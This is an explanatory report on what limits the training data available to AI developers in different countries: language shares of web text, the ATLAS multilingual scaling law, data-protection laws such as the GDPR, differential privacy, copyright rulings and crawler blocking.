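Icelandic has nearly 180 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil. Small shares of pages are rough estimates, because language-identification software probably undercounts languages written in non-Latin scripts. They also change from crawl to crawl. Basque's share was 0.031% in September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), and 0.049% six months later.

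Burkert's list leaves out Hindi, which has about 610 million speakers. FineWeb2, a public collection of filtered web text, contains 11.17 billion words of Hindi, while its English counterpart contains over 14 trillion, more than 1,200 times as many, according to Nvidia and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). Estimates of Hindi's share of the whole web vary. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026) finds Hindi on less than 0.1% of websites, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates its share at 3.8% of web pages, and 0.75% for the million most visited sites. FineWeb2 is the better guide for a forecast because the text that developers can collect matters most.

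English is even more dominant in ready-made datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that English accounts for 57% of the volume of text datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that multilingual datasets that include English make up another 30%.

### A scaling law for many languages

A model learning Tamil can also learn from text in other languages. The gain is called cross-lingual transfer, and a forecaster needs to know how much Tamil text a given amount of English is worth. To measure this, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces the number of tokens with effective data:

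D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i × S(D_i) + τ_other × S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, whose loss the law predicts. D_i is the number in language i, one of a few other languages that each get their own weight, τ_i. The fit was best when these were the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target in training, though related languages can also be used. D_other is the number of tokens in all remaining languages, which share a single weight. A weight of 0.1 means ten tokens of another language count as much as one token of the target language.

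The function S discounts repeated text using Muennighoff's formula, with 1/λ in place of R*, so repeating a language's text can't raise its value above 1 + 1/λ times its number of unique tokens.

Counting foreign text greatly improved the predictions. For models trained on several languages, a Chinchilla law had an R² of 0.64, and on the largest models, which the team held out of the fit, it did worse than guessing the average loss. ATLAS had an R² of 0.98 overall and 0.89 on the largest models. Most of the improvement came from adding the "everything else" term. Separate weights for individual languages helped mainly with new mixtures, where they raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82.

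Longpre's team also compared models trained on one language each: English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi or Swahili. The curves were nearly parallel, so extra compute and data bring similar returns in each language. While fresh text is available, there is little sign in these six languages that a country's data makes its developers fall further behind with every increase in scale. The Hindi and Swahili curves bend upward only after the models have repeated the available text many times, so the disadvantage seems to come from the amount of text rather than the language.

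### Which languages help each other?

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between two languages by first training a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and recording its loss. They then counted how many tokens a model trained half on each language needed to reach the same loss. If the second language has no effect, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the second language slowed learning of the target language.

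Eighty language pairs were measured directly and the rest were estimated. English was among the five most helpful partner languages for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Languages that share a script helped each other more, probably because the model can reuse pieces of words. But the average score was negative both for pairs that share a script (−0.23) and for pairs that don't (−0.39). So when the target language has plenty of text of its own, a partner language chosen at random is more likely to hinder than to help.

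Across all language pairs, how much one language helped another was also almost uncorrelated with how much the second helped the first, although the scores in the two directions were similar for close relatives such as French and Spanish.

ATLAS gives each language a fixed weight, which may be too simple. Guo, Ren and colleagues at ByteDance ran over 300 experiments with 5 to 100 billion tokens for *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025). They found that transfer between languages weakens as total training data grows and as the target language's share of the mixture rises. A weight measured in a small experiment will therefore probably overstate how much English text helps at frontier scale.

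### A language with 50 billion tokens

Suppose a language has 50 billion unique tokens, slightly more than FineWeb2 has for Hindi if each word takes three or four tokens. The repetition constant λ is 0.25 and the weight of English text is 0.1, both invented for this example. The last column shows the size of the data term of the loss relative to a single pass, using β = 0.366 from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

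| Training text | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, one pass | 50 billion | 50 billion | 100% |
| Own text, four passes | 200 billion | 156 billion | 66% |
| Own text, no limit on passes | | 250 billion | 56% |
| Own text, four passes, plus 2 trillion tokens of English | 2,200 billion | 356 billion | 49% |

Adding English text takes the model past a limit that it can't pass by repeating the language's own text alone. But for a model of the same size, this takes 11 times as much compute as four passes over the language's own text. If the weight were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the data term would be 61%, and further repetition would be the better choice. Even with a weight of 0.1, the data term is almost twice that of a model learning English from the same 2 trillion tokens.

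A developer usually wants the English anyway, because the model also learns whatever the English text contains.

Adding many languages to a small model has a cost, since they compete for the same parameters. Longpre and colleagues describe it with another formula, in which K is the number of languages, all with equal shares of the training text:

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

The estimates are 0.11 for φ and −0.04 for ψ. The positive φ means that each added language takes up some of the model's capacity, and the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, but total compute rises 3.8-fold, which is nearly as much as training four separate models would take.

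A country can avoid much of this disadvantage by starting from an existing multilingual model and training it further on its own language. For models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch overtook this approach only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer with 50 billion unique tokens would need three to six passes through the data to reach that point.

### Models in a language and models from a country

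Forecasters can easily confuse how good AI will be in a country's language with how good the models built by that country's developers will be. Scarce text in the language directly limits only AI's performance in that language.

China is a good test of how much language matters. The assessments cited earlier put the leading Chinese models only three to eight months behind American ones, a smaller gap than we would expect if Chinese developers had only Chinese text. A developer restricted to Chinese web pages would have about an eighth as much text as one restricted to English. In the earlier example of a frontier run, cutting 16 trillion fresh tokens to 2 trillion would raise the loss by 0.035 under the corrected Chinchilla constants, slightly more than a tenfold cut in compute would. Chinese developers already have less compute than American ones, so an added penalty of that size should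 have put them far behind.

The simplest explanation is that Chinese developers don't face this penalty, because they train on English text too. Other factors, such as distillation, may also have shortened the lag, so the comparison doesn't rule out a language penalty. But South Korean developers also seem to avoid it. Korean accounts for 0.84% of Common Crawl pages, yet South Korea was one of the seven countries with a model in Microsoft's top 200.

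The best model in a language can come from abroad, as in Nigeria. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five languages on 100 questions about Nigeria's official statistics, such as its fertility rate. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama are small open-weight models adapted to African languages, including some of Nigeria's.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
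| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 21% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen3 | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| N-ATLaS | 15% | 12% | 8% |
| AfroLlama | 11% | 6% | 5% |

The three American models did better in Yorùbá than either adapted model did in any language. With 100 questions per cell, differences of a few points mean little, but this gap is fairly large. The adapted models have only 8 billion parameters, so the result shows how much a model's general strength matters but doesn't show that adaptation is useless.

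### How large is the gap between languages in 2026?

The same experiment shows whether a model doesn't know a fact or fails to recall it in a particular language. Afolabi and colleagues asked matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the eight models averaged about 50% on those two countries and 20% on Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the Nigerian score by only 9 points, so they concluded that missing knowledge is a bigger problem than language.

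That is true of questions about Nigerian statistics, but it understates the effect of language because the models answered few of those questions correctly even in English. On questions about the United States, switching from English to Yorùbá cut average accuracy from 50% to 27%.

The missing knowledge is mostly statistical. When Afolabi's team asked its best model questions in English about all 54 African countries, it answered 98% correctly on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. For the Nigerian questions, 81 of the 100 answers come from one survey report. A ministry that wants a model to report its official figures correctly may do better to publish them in a form that developers can easily collect, or to connect the model to a database, than to pay for more training in the local language.

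Translation gives a broader measure. Burkert and colleagues had over 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again, and three AI judges compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. The gap in quality between languages with a lot of text and those with little has been narrowing with newer models.

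Grammar is harder for language models. Burkert's team asked linguists for sentences that depend on rules English lacks, then had the models judge whether each was correct. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. The linguists had chosen sentences that earlier models had misjudged, so models would score higher on ordinary text. Still, a model that writes fluent Finnish may miss mistakes that a careful Finnish editor would catch.

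### Translating the training data

Developers can also translate English text into the target language before training. Under the ATLAS law, a good translation turns text with a low weight into text that counts almost fully. Nvidia and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, used models including Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to translate English documents into India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages. The resulting collection has about 2.83 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Sangraha, an earlier open collection for the same number of languages. In tests on twelve of the languages, models further trained on a mixture of the translations and natural Indian-language text did better on knowledge and reasoning than models trained on public collections.

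Translation can supply general knowledge that is scarce in Hindi or Tamil, such as an explanation of how a transformer works, but not local facts missing from the English documents. It also makes the first of the two questions depend less on how much people have written in a language and more on whether someone has the compute and a good enough model to translate into it.

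## How do data-protection laws change the data available for training?

Data-protection laws may prevent developers from using some of the text that exists in a language, because they restrict the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Much of the web contains personal data, including forum posts, news stories and staff directories, as do nearly all medical records and chatbot conversations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, has become a model for many other countries' laws.

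### Collecting, training and erasing

Under the GDPR, a developer that copies a web page containing personal data needs one of six legal bases. Developers cannot get consent, the best-known basis, from everyone who appears on the web. Analysts think that only "legitimate interest" fits the way leading developers train their models, according to Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*. To rely on it, a developer needs a lawful purpose and a real need for the data, and its interests must outweigh those of the people concerned.

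A developer must justify training on personal data as well as collecting it. It must also keep records, secure the data and let people object. These duties rarely rule out a whole dataset, but they raise costs and encourage developers to filter out sensitive pages before training.

The duty to erase personal data is the hardest to apply to AI. A developer can delete someone's posts from a dataset, but a trained model has no separate record of them to delete, only parameters that the posts helped adjust. Retraining the model without the posts would work, but it is cheaper to stop the model from repeating the information.

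### Who has to comply?

The GDPR also binds many developers outside Europe. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, set out four cases:

| Developer's location | Data about people in the EU | Data about people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| US | GDPR applies | GDPR doesn't apply |

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers an American developer with no European establishment only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. OpenAI meets this condition because Europeans use ChatGPT. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

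The GDPR restricts European developers more than foreign ones, though it affects both. A French company has to follow it even when training on an American's blog, while a Californian company doesn't. The law is also harder to enforce against companies with no assets in Europe. When the Italian data-protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone could still download the trained model.

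### European law in late 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national authorities, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training if the developer passes the usual tests. It also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that for a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it must be insignificant. If a developer trained unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model.

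In June 2024, Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data-protection authority asked it to. In April 2025, it announced that it would go ahead, using adults' public posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused in May, finding on a preliminary assessment that legitimate interest was a sufficient legal basis, and Meta began training a few days later. The law delayed Meta's access to one source of data by about 11 months, but Meta still released a new generation of its Llama models in that time.

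EU data-protection rules may soon become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would narrow the definition of personal data and state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the member states opposed the article on AI training. The Council of the EU, which represents them, accepted a version of it in the position it announced in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026.

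The EU member states' negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), developers could rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data, but would still have to weigh it against people's interests and respect their right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, would be allowed in a training set only if it got there by accident. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

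By contrast, the campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the same legal provision would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful. The disagreement is about whether authorities could still find that a person's interests outweigh a developer's. If they could, the change would mostly reduce legal risk, because developers already rely on legitimate interest.

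None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. A forecast made now should therefore use the existing rules and include looser ones as a scenario for around 2028.

### China, India and the United States

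Kai-Fu Lee expected China to pass a privacy law eventually, and China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. The United States has privacy laws for specific areas, such as health and children's data, and about twenty states have general privacy laws, but Congress had not passed a general federal law by the end of 2025.

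| | Legal basis for training | Posts that people have made public | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually legitimate interest | Covered like other personal data | Covered if they serve or monitor people in the EU |
| China | Consent or another listed basis, with no general legitimate interest | Usable within a "reasonable" scope unless the person refuses | Covered if they serve people in China or analyse their behaviour |
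| India | Consent or certain listed uses | Outside the Act if the person published them | Covered if they offer goods or services to people in India |
| United States | No general requirement | Mostly outside the state laws | Depends on the state and sector |

As written, China's law is stricter than Europe's in one respect, because developers can't rely on legitimate interest. In practice, much depends on what regulators consider a reasonable use of public information. The text of a law is therefore a poor measure of how much data developers can use, and a forecaster who ranked countries by how strict their laws are could easily put China and Europe in the wrong order.

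India's data-protection Act leaves the public web largely available for training but covers private conversations with chatbots, which American companies may collect through their free subscriptions. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of the duties.

American regulators can also make developers delete models over privacy violations. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, required the photo company Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had developed from users' photos without proper consent.

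### What happened to ordinary companies

Demirer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of how the GDPR changed companies' use of data. They obtained monthly records for 2015 to 2021 from one of the world's largest cloud providers, showing how much data each customer stored and how much computation it bought. Their main sample has about 37,000 companies.

They compared companies that used data centres only in Europe with companies that used them only in the United States. Each European company's trend was measured against American companies in the same industry with similar earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR took effect. Afterwards they separated gradually:

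| European companies relative to American ones | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −13% | −26% |
| Computation | −8% | −15% |

The European companies didn't necessarily delete anything. Their storage may simply have grown more slowly.

The comparison is fairly convincing. The results were similar for companies that used no other cloud provider, so switching providers doesn't explain them. They were also similar for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers to move data to. Cloud prices had changed similarly in the two regions. The comparison ends in March 2020 to exclude the effects of the pandemic.

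To estimate the cost, Demirer's team treated data and computation as two ingredients that a company combines to produce useful information:

I = (ω × C^ρ + a × D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

I is the information produced, C is the computation and D is the stored data. The weights ω and a show how much a company relies on each ingredient. The exponent ρ determines how easily the company can replace one with the other, through the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The estimates of σ lie between 0.34 and 0.44. If σ is 0.4, a 10% rise in the price of data relative to computation lowers the ratio of data to computation by only about 4%. Data and computation are therefore strong complements, meaning a company can't easily make up for less of one with more of the other.

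The GDPR had the same effect on companies' choices as a 20% increase in the price of storing data. The equivalent increase was 25% for the smallest fifth of companies and 13% for the largest fifth. But data made up only 19% of the cost of producing information, so that cost rose by just under 4%. Information is in turn a small part of a company's total costs. In software, for example, it accounts for about 12%, so total costs rose by about 0.5%.

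| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 24% | 0.47% |
| Other services | about 17% | 0.15% |
| Manufacturing | about 17% | 0.06% |

The last column probably understates the burden, because it covers costs that grow with the amount of data and leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data-protection officer. It is also hard to reconcile with the 15% fall in software companies' computation. According to the model, a 4% rise in the cost of information should lead these companies to use 3% or 4% less of it relative to their other inputs. Fixed costs, legal caution or abandoned projects might explain the rest of the fall, and any of these could matter more to a country's AI industry than a half-per-cent rise in its costs.

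### Do these results apply to AI developers?

The finding about complements implies that a country can't make up for restricted data just by buying chips. The Chinchilla law has the same property in a milder form. With both exponents at about 0.36, the elasticity of substitution between model size and training tokens is 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. If the amount of text is fixed, even an infinitely large model doesn't reduce the data term of the loss. Restrictions on data can also reduce the demand for chips, as they seem to have done among European companies.

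The percentages themselves don't apply to AI developers. Demirer's team left out multinational companies, and nearly all leading AI developers are multinationals. The comparison also ended more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Ordinary companies mostly store records about their own customers and staff, while AI developers mostly collect public text.

Storage is also a trivial expense for a language-model developer. At four bytes a token, the 16 trillion tokens in the frontier example take up 64 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives, so a 20% increase in storage costs would make no difference. The developer's legal right to use the text does matter, but it can't be determined from the cloud records.

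### What would a mathematical guarantee cost?

None of the laws above requires developers to prove that a model reveals nothing about anyone. They can come close with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one piece of data can affect the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a model once with a particular piece of text and once without it. For any possible set of results, the method guarantees that

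P(with the text) ≤ e^ε × P(without the text) + δ

P is the probability of getting one of those results. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stricter guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

At each training step, the program calculates how each example would adjust the parameters. It shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, averages all the adjustments and adds random noise. The shrinking limits each example's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The noise also hides useful patterns, so the developer has to average out the noise over huge batches of text.

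In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) uses an ε of 2, so adding one piece of text can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance (δ). Tests on about a million training samples found no sign that the model had memorised any of them, while all of Google's ordinary Gemma models had memorised some text.

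However, the guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people. It weakens quickly when someone's information appears in several sequences, and the training set could include the same document up to seven times. With seven sequences, the factor rises from 7.4 to e^14, or about 1.2 million. That is a worst case and doesn't mean the model will leak anything, but a law that protects people would require a guarantee for each person.

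The method takes a lot of compute. VaultGemma's batch size and number of training steps imply that it processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over its 13-trillion-token dataset. By the 6ND approximation, that took 3.2 × 10^23 operations, over half of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a model 70 times as large. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a developer without the privacy guarantee would have used the same compute to train a model of about 53 billion parameters.

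| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without the guarantee | GPT-2, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's training recipe, so part of its performance gap with Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer recipe.

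McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* that the best model size is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. Beyond a certain point, extra compute barely improves the model unless the developer has data from more people or accepts a weaker privacy guarantee. With one 512-token sequence from each of 100 million people and ε at 1, loss stops improving at about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the compute in the frontier example. These figures come from small models that fill in missing words, the largest with 778 million parameters, so the exact limits for chatbots are uncertain.

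Population would matter much more if countries trained models on private records under strict privacy guarantees. McKenna's team estimates that a good model with a billion parameters might need data from a billion people, even with a loose privacy guarantee (ε = 10). India and China have enough people to supply that data, but Israel does not.

A more realistic use of differential privacy is to take an ordinary model and apply the method only when training it further on sensitive records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tried this with a 6-billion-parameter model and Wikipedia articles it hadn't seen. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and checked its factual claims:

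| Further training | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On AI topics, the stricter guarantee eliminated the benefit of the new articles. The private models also often predicted text better than the ordinary model while getting more facts wrong. A forecast based on loss would therefore miss the increase in factual errors, which is a serious problem for a hospital or court that needs a reliable model.

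### Does privacy law hold Europe back?

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, written for the European Commission, made the influential argument that limits on storing and processing data raise costs and make it hard to build large datasets for training AI. The fall in data storage supports the claim about costs. Demirer and colleagues also cite studies finding that the GDPR reduced investment in technology start-ups and the development of new apps. If those findings are right, privacy law may be one cause of Europe's shortage of capital as well as an alternative explanation for its weakness in AI.

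Strict privacy law doesn't stop a country from developing strong models. Of the seven countries with a model in Microsoft's 2025 top 200, France applies the GDPR and the United Kingdom applies a near copy of it. The European Commission has judged data protection adequate in three others: South Korea, Israel and, for commercial organisations, Canada. India had no model on the list, even though the main duties in its new data-protection Act hadn't yet taken effect. Seven countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect, however, and having one model in the top 200 is a weak test of national capability.

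The GDPR probably limits Europe's AI capability less than its shortage of compute does. If the GDPR removed 26% of a frontier developer's training text, which is probably far too high an estimate for public web pages, the developer's reducible loss would rise by about 6% under the corrected Chinchilla constants. Europe has roughly a fourteenth of the compute of the United States, and a developer with a fourteenth of a frontier developer's compute would have about 60% more reducible loss.

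Draghi's report gives other reasons for Europe's weakness. It found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and that nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The effect of talent is harder to separate from that of capital. Europe had researchers such as the founders of Mistral, France's best-known developer, but they had been paid by American-owned companies, DeepMind and Meta.

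Privacy law may delay Europeans' access to AI models more than it delays European companies in building them. In 2024 Meta kept versions of Llama that could interpret images out of the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation.

Weakening the law might not help European developers catch up. noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argues that the Council's proposal would mostly benefit American companies because few European ones have as much data or capital. This argument is plausible for conversations and social-media posts, which large American platforms already hold. It is weaker for public web text, because European developers currently follow stricter rules than their competitors for non-European data and would gain if those rules were relaxed.

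The GDPR could also increase the supply of data by making people more willing to share it. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid tested this at a large telecoms company and found that more customers let it use their data after it asked for consent as the GDPR requires, though they remained cautious about the most sensitive kinds. Aridor and colleagues found that the customers who still allowed tracking after the GDPR were more valuable to advertisers on average. Both studies are about marketing, so they are only indirect evidence about AI training.

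Health records are probably where trust could matter most, because developers can't collect them from the open web. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will let approved researchers and companies use patients' records in secure facilities, including to train algorithms. Patients will be able to opt out. Most of these provisions apply only from 2029, so any benefit to European medical AI is some years away.

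## How do copyright law, website blocking and limits on data transfers change access to data?

Copyright covers more of the web than data-protection law does, because someone owns the rights to nearly every recent article, book or blog post, whether or not it mentions a real person. Website owners can also block programs that collect text for training, and governments can bar companies from sending data abroad.

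Whether one of these barriers belongs in a national forecast depends on whom it binds:

- A rule that binds developers working in the country reduces the data they can use and leaves their foreign competitors alone. It belongs in a forecast of the models the country's firms develop.
- A rule that binds data from the country affects any developer who wants that data. It mostly changes how well AI handles the country's own affairs, although domestic developers gain an advantage if they are exempt.
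- A rule that binds models sold in the country applies to domestic and foreign developers alike. It affects which models people there can use, and when.

Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so a country's law mostly binds developers working there. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an illegal copy, because the model didn't store the photographs. Getty has permission to appeal, but if the ruling stands, a developer can train in a country with looser rules and sell the model in Britain.

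### How copyright rules differ

| | May a company train on copyrighted text without permission? | Can the owner refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the case | No general right to refuse | Courts haven't settled it |
| EU | Yes, with lawful access | Yes, in a machine-readable form | In force |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Generally no | In force since 2019 |
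| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No | In force since 2021 |
| United Kingdom | Only for non-commercial research | Yes | Government undecided on reform |
| India | Yes, in return for royalties | No | Proposal from December 2025 |

The EU's rule is in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, and Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception that copyright owners can't opt out of. The AI Act also requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Its preamble extends this to models trained elsewhere, but lawyers dispute how far a preamble can bind a company that did its copying outside the EU. A week after the London ruling, a Munich court decided against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. It held that a model that can reproduce lyrics does contain a copy of them, and that the Article 4 exception doesn't cover such copies.

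Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone use a work for data analysis, provided the purpose isn't to enjoy what the work expresses and the use doesn't unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis would probably count as unreasonable harm. In Singapore, a website's terms of use can't remove the right to copy for data analysis, but a developer who gets around a paywall loses that right because their access isn't lawful.

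In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Writers and musicians objected, and the government no longer prefers that option. A committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers would pay a share of their revenue once they earned money from a model. Because the charge would fall on revenue, it could also apply to foreign companies selling in India.

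Permissive copyright law isn't enough to produce strong models. Japan and Singapore have permissive laws, but neither was among the seven countries with a model in Microsoft's 2025 top 200, while Britain and France were, despite stricter rules.

### What have American courts decided?

American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges consider four factors, usually giving most weight to whether the copying serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

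In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, according to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing, as Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement* notes.

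If an average book has 130,000 tokens, those books contain about 63 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the text in the earlier example of a frontier run. The settlement cost over ten times what MiniMax spent on compute for research and training in a year. But the settlement was for pirating the books, and Alsup also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $20 a copy, the same books would have cost under $10 million before the cost of scanning, which a fairly small developer could afford.

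Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but on much narrower grounds. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery says that the decision binds only the 13 authors who sued, and that the judge blamed them for making "the wrong arguments". According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge thought that training a language model is usually not fair use.

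The only ruling by an appeals court went against the developer. Ross Intelligence used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search engine. The trial judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025), after revising his own 2023 decision. The Third Circuit upheld that result on 29 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). It called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

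The Ross decision is a poor guide to cases about chatbots. The court stressed that it wasn't ruling on generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Its decisions also don't bind courts in California or New York, where the main cases are. The risk seems greatest for a specialised product that competes with the source of its training data. A country that plans to build a legal or medical model from a commercial publisher's database should take the case seriously.

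*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) still described the question as unsettled on 5 November. In New York, the last written arguments in the main cases against OpenAI were due the next day, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). In California, the judge in a case about song lyrics seemed open to Anthropic's defence at one hearing in October (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called its arguments "slippery" at a later one (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

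The American government has taken the developers' side. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training is fair use, that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that a licensing requirement would help foreign competitors who ignore American copyright. Courts don't have to accept these arguments. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office was more cautious, concluding that some training may be fair use and some may not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports.

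An American ruling against training on copyrighted text would affect every national forecast, because most frontier developers work in the United States. If they had to remove text or wait for licences, the frontier would advance more slowly and other countries' lags behind it could shrink. Forecasters should therefore include a scenario in which such a ruling slows the frontier as well as the United States.

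*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) used material from Norway's national library to test how copyrighted text affects model performance. Newspapers and books improved results on Norwegian tests overall, but fiction may have made them worse. Losing access to copyrighted text would probably hurt performance more in a small language than in English, because a small language has few other sources of carefully edited text.

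### How do websites block crawlers?

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may visit, but crawlers can ignore it.

Ignoring a site's robots.txt file has different legal consequences in different places. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt file doesn't break the US law against circumventing technical protections (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). In the EU, the same file can count as a machine-readable opt-out from Article 4, the copyright exception for text and data mining. A European developer may therefore have to leave out pages that an American competitor can use.

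Paid crawling lets websites block crawlers that don't pay, rather than only ask them to stay away. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began testing such a system in July 2025. Its servers refuse a crawler's request and send back a price. The crawler can then repeat the request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) documented the first wave of blocking in *Consent in Crisis* by checking 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for three public training sets. Within a year, sites holding at least 5% of the text in C4, one of these sets, had fully barred AI crawlers. The share was 28% for the most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, often without a matching instruction in robots.txt.

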